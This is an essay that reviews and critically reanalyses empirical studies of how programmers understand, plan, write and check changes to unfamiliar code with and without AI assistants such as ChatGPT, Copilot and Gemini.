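In the registration study, three unassisted participants read top-down at some point, compared with one ChatGPT user. The groups' success rates showed the same split in the opposite direction, so chance could explain this difference as easily as that one.

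Only P9, who was unassisted, began that way. They ran the application before changing anything, tried out the front end's existing features, and traced the flow of execution from the registration window. P9 finished in 29 minutes, faster than anyone else in either group, and was the only one of the ten participants who never got stuck. P9 made two web searches, while the other unassisted participants made between 6 and 36.

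The trace helped when P9 reached internalClient.ts, which contained a TypeScript utility type, a shorthand that builds one data definition out of another. P9 did not understand the type, but had already followed the registration through the code, and so could work out what data had to come back at that point and carry on. ChatGPT could probably have explained the utility type in seconds, but P9 needed to know what this application expected, which ChatGPT could infer only from the surrounding code.

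The fastest ChatGPT user, P2, also understood the application well and asked narrow questions about what was unfamiliar, such as particular TypeScript features and Axios, a library for sending requests to a server. P2 sent 11 prompts, the fewest in the group, and finished in 48 minutes. But making few queries did not by itself ensure success, since one unassisted participant gave up after only six searches.

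One case can't show whether tracing alone made P9 fast, because people who start by tracing a program may simply be better programmers. P9's approach is also possible with AI, since a ChatGPT user can trace the application first and ask questions afterwards. The prospect of a quick answer may tempt people to start with whatever code is in front of them, since that is what they can paste, but the study is too small to test this.

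### Short snippets and ready explanations

Participants in the registration study could use ChatGPT for anything. Other researchers have studied explanation alone by giving people a short piece of code and comparing how they read it with and without an assistant. These experiments leave out searching a large project, but they allow tighter control.

Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) built an assistant, described in *TARS*, that explains code inside the editor. Users select code and run a command instead of writing a prompt. Beforehand, they fill in a questionnaire about their expertise, role and preferred style, and the tool passes their answers to the language model so that a beginner and a senior engineer get different explanations.

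Eighteen practitioners, researchers and students explained four Java snippets in writing, two with TARS and two without any AI. The snippets had their original comments removed. Half the group started with TARS and half without it, and the researchers rotated the snippets between the conditions, so this experiment avoids the order problem in the Copilot studies. TARS ran on GPT-4.1 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models.

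Participants took an average of 224 seconds per snippet with TARS and 304 seconds without it. Todisco and colleagues present this as a 26 percent gain in speed, but the p-value was 0.085, above the usual threshold. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of times as if they came from different people. Comparing each participant's own times with and without TARS would have suited the design better, and could have shown more clearly whether TARS saved time.

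Participants wrote about equally good explanations in both conditions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the explanations' average similarity in meaning to the original documentation was 0.888 with TARS and 0.886 without. When the researchers graded the explanations by hand, they judged seven fully correct with TARS and four without, and most in both conditions only partly correct.

Todisco and colleagues also write that participants reported lower cognitive load with TARS. But participants rated their workload only for the TARS condition, and the researchers compared the ratings with the midpoint of the scale. The ratings suggest that using TARS felt easy, though they can't show that it felt easier than reading the code alone.

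White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, made the missing comparison and measured mental effort directly as well as asking participants about it. They used a method that car-safety researchers developed to study distracted drivers. A small motor on the participant's shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the participant presses a button on the thumb as soon as they feel it. The more attention the main task takes, the slower the response.

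Twenty computer science students each read six Java snippets of about 30, 45 or 70 lines. For one snippet of each length, they could use Gemini, Google's chat assistant, in a browser on a second monitor. They had four to six minutes to read each snippet, depending on its length, and then answered four multiple-choice questions without Gemini but with the code still on the screen.

From 8,048 button presses, the researchers estimated that reactions were 11.2 percent slower when Gemini was available (p < 0.001). In their model, having Gemini available added 0.1536 to the base-2 logarithm of the reaction time, which multiplies the reaction time by about 1.112. The researchers excluded periods when participants were typing, because typing a prompt also makes it physically harder to press the button. Including those periods would have raised the estimate to 13.5 percent.

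The students did not notice the extra effort, as their ratings of workload and difficulty did not differ significantly between the conditions. This is a reason to be wary of the favourable ratings for TARS. Their comprehension did not measurably improve either, with average scores of 3.22 out of 4 with Gemini and 3.23 without. Students got full marks on half or more of the snippets, so the questions were probably too easy to reveal a benefit.

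White and colleagues argue that an assistant adds a second task to the reading, because the programmer also has to write prompts, read the replies and compare them with the code. That fits the reactions during reading, which were 12.7 percent slower with Gemini. Reactions were also 6.9 percent slower during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available. The researchers suggest that the students had skipped some of the tracing that builds a mental model and had to work harder afterwards. A milder explanation is that the students had spent part of their reading time on Gemini's replies and still had code to read during the questions.

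White and colleagues acknowledge that slower reactions may not be a bad sign, since people also work harder when they are more engaged. The size of the effect may also differ in other settings, because half of the students never or rarely used language models and all of them had to look back and forth between two screens. The effect may be smaller for programmers who are used to an assistant in their editor. The students' experience with Java made no significant difference to the effect.

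Students' written comments help explain how they could work harder without understanding more. Some formed their own view of the code first and used Gemini only to confirm it. Most used Gemini's explanation as a guide to the overall structure, checking it against the code when that was complicated and trusting it when the code was simple. One of these students had moved from reading small blocks to reading whole methods at a time. Roughly a quarter read the explanation in place of the code, which they skimmed or barely looked at. One student who relied on Gemini's text found it long and hard to follow, and missed important information that was plain in the code.

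In *Beyond the Prompt*, researchers used eye tracking to record where novices looked while writing summaries of code. AI assistance changed which parts of the code the novices looked at and how often. It also led to longer summaries, but had no significant effect on measures of summary quality. The less experienced novices tended to ask the AI directly for a summary, while others asked about specific code or had the AI evaluate a summary.

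Student developers in another experiment gave the AI chat less than 1 percent of their visual attention while interpreting code, compared with nearly 19 percent during mechanical work such as installing packages. Fraser, Deng and Thai (2025), in *How customization supports developer engagement*, tracked the eyes of these Python developers, who had one to five years of experience, as they used an editor with AI features. One short task involved an unfamiliar library and the other a cryptic function. The developers even ignored accurate suggestions that would have saved time.

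The three carried out the study as graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley. It appeared in DORA's *State of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2025), an annual report from a Google research programme. Fraser and colleagues do not give the number of participants in the report, or any results for people working without AI. They suggest that AI adds cognitive load when developers are trying to understand code. Harlan and Fadden (2026), in *The new AI literacy*, take the result as a sign that experienced developers know when to turn the assistant off. Gaze data can't establish either claim, because people may ignore a chat window when they don't need it.

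The type of task probably matters a great deal here. A cryptic function fits on one screen, and a programmer can work out what it does by studying it long enough. But in the registration study, the relevant code was scattered across a large project, and most participants with ChatGPT used it to understand the system.

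## Planning the change and writing it

Anderson and colleagues found that, on the registration task, both groups spent on average less than 8 percent of their time in Polya's planning phase, roughly a quarter in acting, and most of the rest in understanding. Still, all ten participants planned to some extent, breaking the problem into parts and deciding how to proceed.

All five unassisted participants outlined their changes before making them, in code comments or in some other form. Of the five with ChatGPT, one wrote an outline, two asked ChatGPT for a plan, and two did neither.

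### Who writes the outline

One of the five programmers using ChatGPT wrote their own outline, compared with all five in the other group. This is one of the sharpest contrasts in the study, and it falls just under the usual significance threshold (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.048). If ChatGPT's plans also count as outlines, the ChatGPT group rises to three of five and p rises to 0.44. The first count measures who did the planning, while the second measures how many people had a plan to work from, and on that measure the groups may not differ at all.

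Outlining also stands out partly because Anderson and colleagues compared the groups on 21 behaviours and drew attention to the most uneven. All ten participants did eight of the 21, so the groups could not have differed on those. With groups this small, a p-value below 0.05 is possible only for behaviours that four to six people did, and only six of the remaining behaviours meet that condition. Even if ChatGPT affected none of those six, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one would split as unevenly as outlining did, assuming that they are independent of one another.

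The task also left little to plan, because the instructions divided it into subtasks. Nine of the ten participants worked through the requested changes in order. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that this may have constrained planning. Without such instructions, programmers would have to work out the subtasks themselves, and an assistant's plan could then help or hurt more.

Outlines may help, since the two successful developers in Robillard's 2004 study had both written down which functions they meant to change. But four of the five unassisted participants in the registration study outlined their steps and still failed to finish.

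### Two ways of using ChatGPT

P10 and P3 both used ChatGPT but planned very differently. P10 broke the task down and worked through it methodically, sending 38 prompts, more than anyone else, and finishing in 75 minutes. For one change, P10 asked for the code and then, in a separate prompt, for a detailed explanation of the reasons behind it. Anderson and colleagues think this approach helped P10 keep track of ChatGPT's suggestions and fit them into the project.

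P3 started giving ChatGPT instructions almost at once, with less explicit guidance, and sent 29 prompts. P3 pasted in the files that needed changing and asked ChatGPT to complete the functions. ChatGPT produced code for every subtask, but the finished feature did not work, and P3 spent much of the remaining time trying to find out why, without success.

The three ChatGPT users who finished sent 11, 28 and 38 prompts, and the two who failed sent 16 and 29, so the number of prompts does not explain who finished. It seems to matter more whether the programmer already knows which part of the job a prompt is for.

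It is harder to say whether P3 failed for lack of a plan. Elsewhere in their paper, Anderson and colleagues describe P3 as handing the coding to the assistant only after browsing the codebase without success. If so, P3's poor understanding of the code explains both the delegation and the missing plan. P10 also had four years of industry experience, while P3 had one.

### Acceleration and exploration

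Early research on Copilot already linked breaking a task down with using an assistant well. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use it, mostly for 20 to 40 minutes each. Copilot then offered suggestions in the editor but had no chat window. Two of the four tasks involved adding to an existing chat application. The researchers built their theory from the recordings by labelling what they saw and grouping the labels, and they designed later tasks to probe it.

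"Grounded Copilot: How Programmers Interact with Code-Generating Models" concluded that programmers used Copilot in two ways. In acceleration, the programmer knows what to write next and uses Copilot to get there faster. In exploration, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find options. Programmers tended to accelerate once they had divided the task into small, well-understood steps, and to explore when they did not know how to divide it. Knowing the programming language seemed to matter less. One participant was not very comfortable with Python but could still accelerate because they knew how the solution should work.

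Programmers read the suggestions differently in each mode. While accelerating, they glanced at a suggestion to see whether it contained the function names or the kind of loop they expected, and they found long suggestions distracting. One rejected a 16-line suggestion after four seconds, saying "Oh God, no." While exploring, they wrote comments as prompts, compared several suggestions, read the code line by line and looked up documentation. They were also more willing to accept flawed code and repair it.

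In total, participants spent 248.6 minutes exploring and 104.7 minutes accelerating. This gap is partly due to the tasks, since everyone whose task depended on an unfamiliar library mostly explored. Programmers changing unfamiliar code will probably start by exploring too. One undergraduate, asked to write the networking part of the chat application, made less progress than anyone else on that task and later admitted relying too much on Copilot, saying "maybe I should have given smaller tasks to Copilot".

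In 2022, Copilot did little to help programmers divide up a task they could not divide themselves. Chat assistants and coding agents can propose a division. They can also take on larger pieces of work, which changes how finely a programmer needs to divide it. Practitioners interviewed for *From Requirements to Code* (2025) described three ways of working: typing most of the code with autocomplete, having a model generate it in increments, and handing over a large portion at once. They broke requirements down to suit the one they were using.

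### Writing first, planning later

Some programmers now get code from an assistant before they have a design. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 76 people, most of them students, as they worked on 25-minute tasks in Python or Java. Participants then watched their screen recordings, divided them into intervals, and labelled what they had intended and done in each. Among the 62 who could use AI, one recurring order was to understand the context, implement code, and then design or plan new code, which Wu and colleagues describe as a reversal of the traditional order. The developers used AI to get some code in place, then refined the design around it.

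This is weaker evidence of a reversal than it sounds. The pattern-search software kept any sequence that appeared in at least 10 percent of participants' records, which could be as few as seven people, and the researchers then picked out the sequences they found meaningful. They searched only the records of people with AI, so the results do not show whether unassisted programmers also work in this order. Many probably do, since programmers often write a rough version to find out what the design should be.

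Wu and colleagues found that intentions to plan or design made up a similar share of intervals with and without AI, with no statistically significant difference. With AI, the share of intervals spent reading was about 15 percentage points lower, and the share spent running code was about 10 points higher. Participants with AI often pasted in code and ran it without taking any steps to understand it. But the unassisted group had only 14 members, and the researchers filled it with people who rarely or never used AI for programming, so the two groups may have worked differently even with the same tools.

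Tool makers have since built planning into coding agents. In the plan mode of products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, the agent explores the codebase and drafts a plan for the programmer to review before it edits anything. The programmer then judges a plan instead of devising one. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a tool for reviewing such plans, points out that this is hard because a plan may contain many proposed changes and assumptions without indicating which ones need attention. It is especially hard for newcomers, who may not know the code well enough to notice a wrong assumption about it.

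Some programmers also keep the assistant's plans for later use. In *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real sessions with chat assistants in code editors, developers had the assistant write plans and progress notes into files, then told it to read those files before continuing. These files were reminders mainly for the assistant, unlike the outline that an unassisted participant in the registration study wrote in comments as a reminder for themselves.

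### Fewer and larger edits

Anderson and colleagues could follow the writing closely because the code editor kept a copy of a file each time a participant saved it.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Total saves by five people | 290 | 134 |
| Lines added or removed per save | 5.7 | 14.9 |
| Average time between saves | 1.43 minutes | 2.65 minutes |
| Median time between saves | 0.62 minutes | 1.35 minutes |

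Each group worked for a little over eight hours in total, so the ChatGPT users did save less often. Multiplying saves by lines per save suggests that they changed about 2,000 lines, compared with about 1,650 for the unassisted group. The two groups therefore changed a similar amount of code, but the ChatGPT users changed more lines per save.

The difference in how often participants saved is less likely to be due to chance than the difference in success rates. Each ChatGPT user saved between 14 and 42 times, and each unassisted participant between 34 and 95 times. If ChatGPT had no effect on saving, a ranking this lopsided would occur about one time in 40.

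Anderson and colleagues suggest that unassisted participants worked more by trial and error, while some ChatGPT users generated larger blocks that they only had to review and update. The first part is plausible, since someone who is unsure how a function behaves may change a line, save the file and see what happens. The second part cannot be the whole explanation, because P10, who saved the fewest times (14), took suggestions from ChatGPT but wrote the code personally. Saving is also partly habit, and a programmer who has just read an explanation may write ten lines by hand before saving.

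All ten participants wrote code themselves and reused code from elsewhere in the project, whether or not they used ChatGPT. The clearest difference was in the other sources they consulted while writing. All five unassisted participants consulted the web. One of the five ChatGPT users did, and all five consulted ChatGPT's suggestions.

### Less typing, more prompting

In their experiment, Shihab and colleagues found that undergraduates spent 30.5 percent of their time writing code without Copilot and 19.8 percent with it (p = 0.008). They also recorded how the code got into the file.

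| How students spent their code-writing time with Copilot | Share |
|---|---|
| Typing or editing by hand | 52.5% |
| Pasting from the Copilot chat | 21.3% |
| Inserting code directly from the chat | 9.3% |
| Accepting autocomplete suggestions | 6.6% |
| Modifying suggestions they had just accepted | 3.7% |

Without Copilot, students spent 95.6 percent of their code-writing time typing and editing by hand. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the time they spent writing code by hand fell from about 29 percent of the whole session to about 10 percent with Copilot. Writing prompts took 14.3 percent of the session, more than writing code by hand.

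The shares measure time, so they understate how much of the code came from Copilot, because pasting 30 lines takes a few seconds and typing them takes minutes. The figure for direct insertion comes from the one student who had that feature. Practice on the first task may explain some of the drop in typing, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The students had mixed feelings about code they had not typed. One liked the suggestions because "suggestions are what I was going to write out", which Barke and colleagues would call acceleration. Another said "since you don't write yourself, it feels very unorganized", and that it was hard to know where to put the code. Deciding where code belongs is a large part of the work in an unfamiliar project, and a chat assistant that returns a working function leaves that decision to the programmer.

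To describe the order of students' activities, Shihab and colleagues calculated transition probabilities. For each activity, they counted how often students moved from it to each of the others, and divided by the total number of moves away from it:

P(A → B) = moves from A to B ÷ all moves from A

Shihab and colleagues calculated how likely students were to move from each activity to every other activity in each condition. After writing a prompt, students went straight to reading the response about 78% of the time. Otherwise, they did something else, such as looking at the code while waiting. The probabilities show a cycle in the Copilot condition of writing a prompt, reading the response and implementing it. The researchers contrast this with a traditional workflow of reading, understanding and implementing.

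The two tables differed far more than chance would explain (permutation test, p < 0.0001). The researchers repeatedly shuffled the data between the conditions and checked how often the shuffled tables differed as much as the real ones. But the tables were bound to differ, because students without Copilot could not write prompts or read responses. The move from prompt to response alone accounts for roughly a third of the total difference (1.86, measured as a sum of squares).

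The cycle is also partly an inference. Each probability covers a single step, so a high chance of going from prompt to response and a high chance of going from response to code do not establish how often students did all three in a row. The labels also do not measure understanding. The analysts recorded students viewing code, but the students may have understood just as much or as little while viewing a response. The tables show that prompting was central to the work, but not how much thinking it replaced.

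### Which offloading goes with success

Three participants in the registration study, P3, P7 and P11, had ChatGPT write or debug code for them. P7 got a complete and correct change to one file from a single request and finished the task. P11 got a small piece of code for the same file but failed the task. P3, who delegated most of the coding, also failed. P2 and P10 took only suggestions from ChatGPT, wrote the changes themselves, and finished.

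Shihab and colleagues found a similar pattern among undergraduates using Copilot, whom they divided into four higher and six lower performers. The lower performers spent significantly more of their code-writing time pasting from the chat (p < 0.001). The higher performers seemed to accept more autocomplete suggestions and paste more of their own code, but these differences were not significant. The researchers interpret this as a sign that stronger students are more selective.

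The p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A chi-square test on ten students could not produce it, so the researchers must have counted stretches of time from the same student as separate observations. One or two students who pasted a lot could account for the result. The researchers also formed the groups afterward, by adding up the tests each student had passed with and without Copilot, so the lower performers were partly the students who were already weaker programmers.

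Professional programmers also did better when they gave the AI less to do at a time. In *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues observed 19 Microsoft developers using the coding agent Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33 issues in projects they had already contributed to. Developers succeeded on 38 percent of issues when they gave the agent the entire description at once, and on 83 percent when they divided the issue into steps. Dividing the issue took more effort, an average of 11 prompts per issue compared with 7. They also succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some code by hand, and on 5 of the 15 where they wrote none.

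Success means the developer was satisfied with the fix, and Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising from so few people. One developer said they handed over self-contained issues whole and guided the agent more closely on issues that touched several parts of the code. If others did the same, the divided issues were harder, and dividing them could help more than it appears to. The result for hand-written code probably overstates its benefit. In 10 of the 14 issues, developers only edited code the agent had proposed, and people are more likely to touch up a fix that nearly works than one that is hopeless.

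These developers succeeded on 14 of 22 issues when they told the agent something about the project that it could not have learned from the issue or the test results, but on only 2 of 7 when they did not. A programmer new to the code has little of this knowledge to offer, so guiding an agent closely may help less in unfamiliar code.

Other researchers have found a similar association. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), the most successful participants gave the assistant code and error output, interpreted its suggestions and decided which to apply. Those who tried its suggestions one by one had almost no direct success. According to *CentaurEval* (2025), people and AI did best on harder tasks when the person resolved ambiguities and set the direction while the AI refined the approach and wrote the code. But 12 of the 15 top performers also used AI for high-level strategy,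 so planning without AI was not what set them apart. Of the 45 participants, 39 used AI to write code.

Planning the work, keeping the pieces small and reviewing each one may be good advice, but these studies cannot establish that it causes success. Skilled programmers find it easier to divide a task, judge a suggestion and write the change themselves, but they would also be more likely to finish without an assistant. In the registration study, industry experience separated the ChatGPT users who finished from those who failed, while delegation did not, because P7 delegated code and still succeeded.

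Programmers may also delegate more because they are already in trouble, as P3 seems to have done. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign strategies at random, for example by telling half the participants to outline the change before they open the assistant. In the registration, Copilot and Cursor studies, participants chose their own strategies. My best guess is that both skill and strategy matter, but we can't tell from this evidence how much a weak programmer would gain by copying a strong one's habits.

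Working programmers seem to believe in understanding the problem first. Jahan, Alam and colleagues interviewed 20 software professionals in Bangladesh in September 2026 for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026). Nineteen said they built up their understanding before delegating unfamiliar work. Fifteen did this by asking AI for explanations and six by consulting documentation or other references. Three had at first delegated such work directly but later changed their approach. Eleven of the 20 reviewed or refined the AI's plans before letting it write code, and six divided tasks into smaller steps. One engineer said, "Only after the plan is finalized do I assign the actual implementation work."

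The interviewees' near-unanimity may not reflect what they do in practice, because they were asked whether they sought explanations first or delegated directly, and seeking explanations sounds more responsible. The question was also about unfamiliar concepts and technologies, which differ somewhat from an unfamiliar codebase, where much of what a programmer needs to learn isn't in any textbook. And because most interviewees relied on an AI's explanations, they had offloaded part of the work of understanding too. In the experiment with Gemini, access to such explanations did not improve students' comprehension scores.

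Some of the interviewees' other answers suggest that they do not always act on their good intentions when they face a deadline. One had generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days, nearly twice the size of the whole registration application, and after two weeks of review had still not looked at every file. Another admitted to sometimes submitting AI-generated code without adequate review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51 percent of developers said they worked without a coding agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, but 59 percent did so when it was faster or easier to do the task by hand. As agents improve, speed will less often be a reason to work without them. One of the professionals in Bangladesh had already used AI to build a project in an unfamiliar set of technologies, and could check that it behaved correctly but could not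 check the code.

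## Testing, checking and looking back

After putting new code into a project, a programmer can run the program to see whether it works, read the code to see whether it is right, or ask whether the approach was sensible. Researchers often group these together as verification, but each can catch mistakes that the others miss. In the registration study by Anderson and colleagues, several participants stored new users' passwords without hashing them (scrambling them so that someone who steals the database can't read them). They knew this was a shortcut and took it because the application was fictional. Another programmer could do the same by accident, and running the feature would not reveal the problem, because the confirmation message appears either way. Reading the function would reveal it, but might not reveal that the project already had a function for the same job.

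### Running the program

All five ChatGPT users in the registration study ran a version of the feature with every part written, and four of them also ran partial versions. Only one of the five unassisted participants ran a complete version, and two ran partial ones.

Participants could run the complete feature only after writing all of it, so this difference may not show that people test more when they have an assistant. The one unassisted participant who ran it was presumably P9, the only one in that group to finish, since finishing meant registering a user in the running application. All the ChatGPT users reached a complete version, though two of these versions did not work. Anderson and colleagues agree that the difference partly reflects the assisted group's greater success.

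Partial runs are a fairer comparison, because anyone who has written one function can try it. The gap was four against two, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. The time limit may have discouraged people from testing as they went. When the ChatGPT users ran something, they probably had more new code to test at once, because they changed more lines between saves. That makes it harder to tell which line caused a failure.

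In Shihab and colleagues' Copilot experiment, undergraduates spent 8.31 percent of their time running the automated tests and viewing the results when they had Copilot, compared with 3.75 percent when they didn't. In a full 30-minute session, that is about two and a half minutes instead of one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.164), but the researchers describe their results as a clear shift from implementation to verification.

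The other figures give that claim little support. With Copilot, students spent a smaller share of their time viewing code, viewing the running application and using the browser's developer tools, which show errors and a page's structure. Together with testing, these activities took 47.9 percent of the time without Copilot and 42.9 percent with it. The total is higher with Copilot only if it includes the 12.5 percent of the time that students spent viewing its responses. Students read these responses both to check suggestions before accepting them and to find out what to do next, and the labels don't separate the two.

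The increase in testing, if it is real, has two other likely causes. Students finished each part of a feature by passing its tests, so those who progressed faster with Copilot had more reason to run them. They also did the Copilot task second, when they already knew how the tests worked.

In surveys, people mainly check AI-written code by running it. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8 percent of the scientists who described their checks ran the code to see whether it worked without errors, 19.4 percent read it, and 2.8 percent used a suite of tests. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 73.3 percent ran the code and checked its output, and 66.4 percent traced its logic in their heads. Only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line before running it. The scientists' figures are probably lower because they described their checks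 in their own words, and people leave things out without prompts.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 99.1 percent of respondents had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. One would expect this from people who check code mostly by running it, since a program can run without errors and still have such a bug. But the survey has no matching figure for code that people wrote themselves, and nearly all programmers have probably missed a subtle bug of their own.

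### Going back to read the code

Qiao and colleagues looked for habits that distinguished graduate students who understood the code well after using Copilot from those who did not. They split the 15 students at the median score on the questions that followed the Copilot task, with eight in the higher group and seven in the lower, and compared what the two groups had done while programming.

| Behaviour with Copilot | Higher scorers (8) | Lower scorers (7) | p-value |
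|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from writing code to viewing code, per student | 10.8 | 2.3 | 0.001 |
| Chance that viewing code came next after writing it | 40.9% | 20.0% | 0.002 |
| Chance that writing code came next after viewing it | 32.9% | 15.6% | 0.032 |
| Chance that writing code came next after viewing the task | 7.4% | 0.7% | 0.020 |
| Share of time writing code | 20.6% | 10.7% | 0.017 |
| Share of time viewing Copilot's responses | 8.2% | 24.0% | 0.004 |

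Qiao and colleagues call the back-and-forth between writing and viewing a verification loop, and it was the behaviour most strongly associated with comprehension. They suggest that a programmer who returns to inserted code can compare it with the code around it, notice inconsistencies and correct a wrong assumption. A programmer can pass the tests without doing any of this. One student passed all 13 tests but scored in the lower group, and said that Copilot had "reduced it to copy and pasting the first solution it gave".

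The higher scorers made 4.7 times as many moves from writing code to viewing code as the lower scorers. Dividing each group's number of moves by its chance of viewing code next suggests that the higher scorers wrote code in about 2.3 times as many separate bouts (about 26, compared with 12). They were also about 2.0 times as likely to view code after each bout, and multiplying the two ratios gives roughly 4.7.

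The number of writing bouts depends heavily on how the code gets into the file. Someone who types a function by hand often stops to look at the screen, while someone who pastes the same function writes it in one bout. The loop may therefore partly reflect typing by hand. The label for viewing code also covers searching through files, so some of these moves may have been students looking for the next place to edit. The recordings therefore don't establish that students were checking the code when they returned to it.

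Task-driven coding, in which students went straight from the task description to writing code, has the largest ratio between the groups in the table, with a rate about ten times as high among the higher scorers. Qiao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the higher scorers kept control of the problem and did not turn to Copilot at once. But even the higher scorers did something else first more than 90 percent of the time, and one student occasionally coding this way could account for the lower group's 0.7 percent.

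A median split of 15 people can show whether a habit and a score went together in this sample, and the verification loop was very clearly associated with higher scores. The split gives 56 possible pairs of one higher scorer and one lower scorer, and a rank-test p-value of about 0.001 means the higher scorer made more of these moves in all but about two of them.

The split can't show much about how comprehension changes as people check more. The lowest score in the higher group was 7.00 out of 15, and the highest in the lower group was 6.66. These two students were put in different groups, while the students with 7.00 and 11.98 were put in the same one. A correlation across all 15 students would have used the scores more fully. Qiao and colleagues also had many behaviours to choose from, since their ten main labels allow 90 different moves from one activity to another. Testing all 90 would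 produce four or five p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. The result for the verification loop is strong enough to hold up even with that many possible tests, but the one for task-driven coding may not be.

The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, as Qiao and colleagues acknowledge. Students who already understood web applications well would find it easier to write code themselves, would have less need to read Copilot's replies and would score higher on the questions. The researchers could test this by checking whether the students who used the loop most had already scored higher on the questions after the unassisted task. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, similarly found that pasted prompts and automatically accepted edits were associated with lower comprehension among people using coding agents. This makes the pattern less likely to be a fluke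 but doesn't establish its cause.

### Judging whether the code is right

Going back to read the code only helps if the programmer can recognise a mistake. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition is false. Automated tests consist largely of assertions, which an assistant can write along with the code.

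Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion about its result. They had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was correct too. They recognised 73.9 percent of the correct assertions but only 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience with programming, Python or assertions made no measurable difference.

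The gap between correct and incorrect assertions was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion is wrong when an item appears twice in the first list. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

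Checking this accurate adds less as assistants improve. Suppose an assistant writes 100 assertions and gets 90 right. Reviewers as accurate as these participants would accept about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and 5 of the 10 faulty ones. Of the accepted assertions, 93 percent would be correct, compared with 90 percent before review. The reviewers would also reject about 23 correct assertions.

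Participants judged assertions with a plain-English comment no more accurately than assertions without one. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, participants were more confident than with no comment, but their accuracy was 54.3 percent, compared with 62.7 percent. That difference was not statistically significant, although accuracy was significantly lower than with comments that matched the assertion exactly.

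Participants who correctly rejected a faulty assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. Most compared the assertion with the description clause by clause. This works when a requirement is missing, but less well when the logic is subtly wrong. They often worked through an example that would break the assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

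The experiment probably understates what programmers can do in practice, where they could run a suspicious example in seconds. The assertions also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models. Kaufman and colleagues argue that the results should carry over because they measured people's understanding, and they expect larger programs to be harder to judge than these single functions. That seems right for unfamiliar code, where the programmer also has to work out what the surrounding code expects. Programmers who let an assistant write both the code and its tests should be careful about treating a passing test as proof, since the test may be wrong too.

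Programmers say they are more suspicious of code written by AI than of code written by people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 65.0 percent of respondents said they would run or inspect the tests when reviewing complicated logic in a change written by AI, compared with 52.1 percent for a change written by a person. About a fifth said they would rewrite part of the logic if AI wrote it, compared with a ninth if a person did.

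Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used eye tracking to see whether such suspicion changes how people read. They asked 32 practitioners to review four Python files of about 77 lines each and labelled some passages as written by an AI tool, though people had written all the code. Each passage had the label for only some reviewers, so any difference had to come from the label.

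Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60 percent longer for a complex 25-line passage. But their eyes jumped just as far from one point to the next as in unlabelled code, and shorter jumps would have indicated closer reading. Many reviewers said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, which was only partly accurate. The files contained deliberate faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

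These people had been asked to review code, and a programmer trying to finish a feature has less reason to be careful. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared six pairs of students, each pair sharing one computer without AI, with seven students working alone with Copilot. The students had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. At the time, Copilot only offered suggestions in the editor.

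The researchers divided what the students said into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and labelled how each episode ended. Students accepted an answer without fully understanding it in 28 percent of episodes with Copilot, compared with 12 percent in human pairs. Welter and colleagues conclude that programmers accept Copilot's suggestions with less scrutiny than a partner's.

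Counting episodes per session gives a slightly different picture. Copilot users averaged 18 episodes, of which about 5 ended in unexamined trust and 10 in understanding. Pairs averaged 35, of which about 4 ended in trust and 22 in understanding. So Copilot users took something on trust about as often as pairs did, but had less than half as many episodes that ended in understanding. A partner can answer a casual question immediately, while Copilot at the time gave users no convenient way to ask one.

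Students were sometimes right to trust Copilot. One was unsure about a suggested command that permanently saves changes to the database, but correctly accepted it, saying "If GitHub Copilot says so, it'll be right." Most of the Copilot users had never used this database library and forgot the command, but in many cases they noticed it in one of Copilot's suggestions and realised that their other functions needed it too.

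One person labelled the episodes and four others checked a sample. The labels depend on what students happened to say aloud, and people explain themselves more to a partner than when working alone. Because nobody worked alone without Copilot, the experiment can't show whether programmers trust code copied from a web page any less than code from Copilot.

### Asking whether the approach is right

Participants in both groups of the registration study rarely reflected on their approach. Anderson and colleagues saw reflection in one of the five ChatGPT users and three of the five unassisted participants. Progress can't explain this gap, because the unassisted group had fewer finished solutions to reflect on. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time. Analysts could also record only reflection that showed in what people said or did.

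On average, both groups spent less than 8 percent of their time in the looking-back phase, running the complete feature and thinking about the result. They spent about as little time planning. The participants wanted to finish a fictional task and would never have to maintain the code, so they may have looked back less than they would at work.

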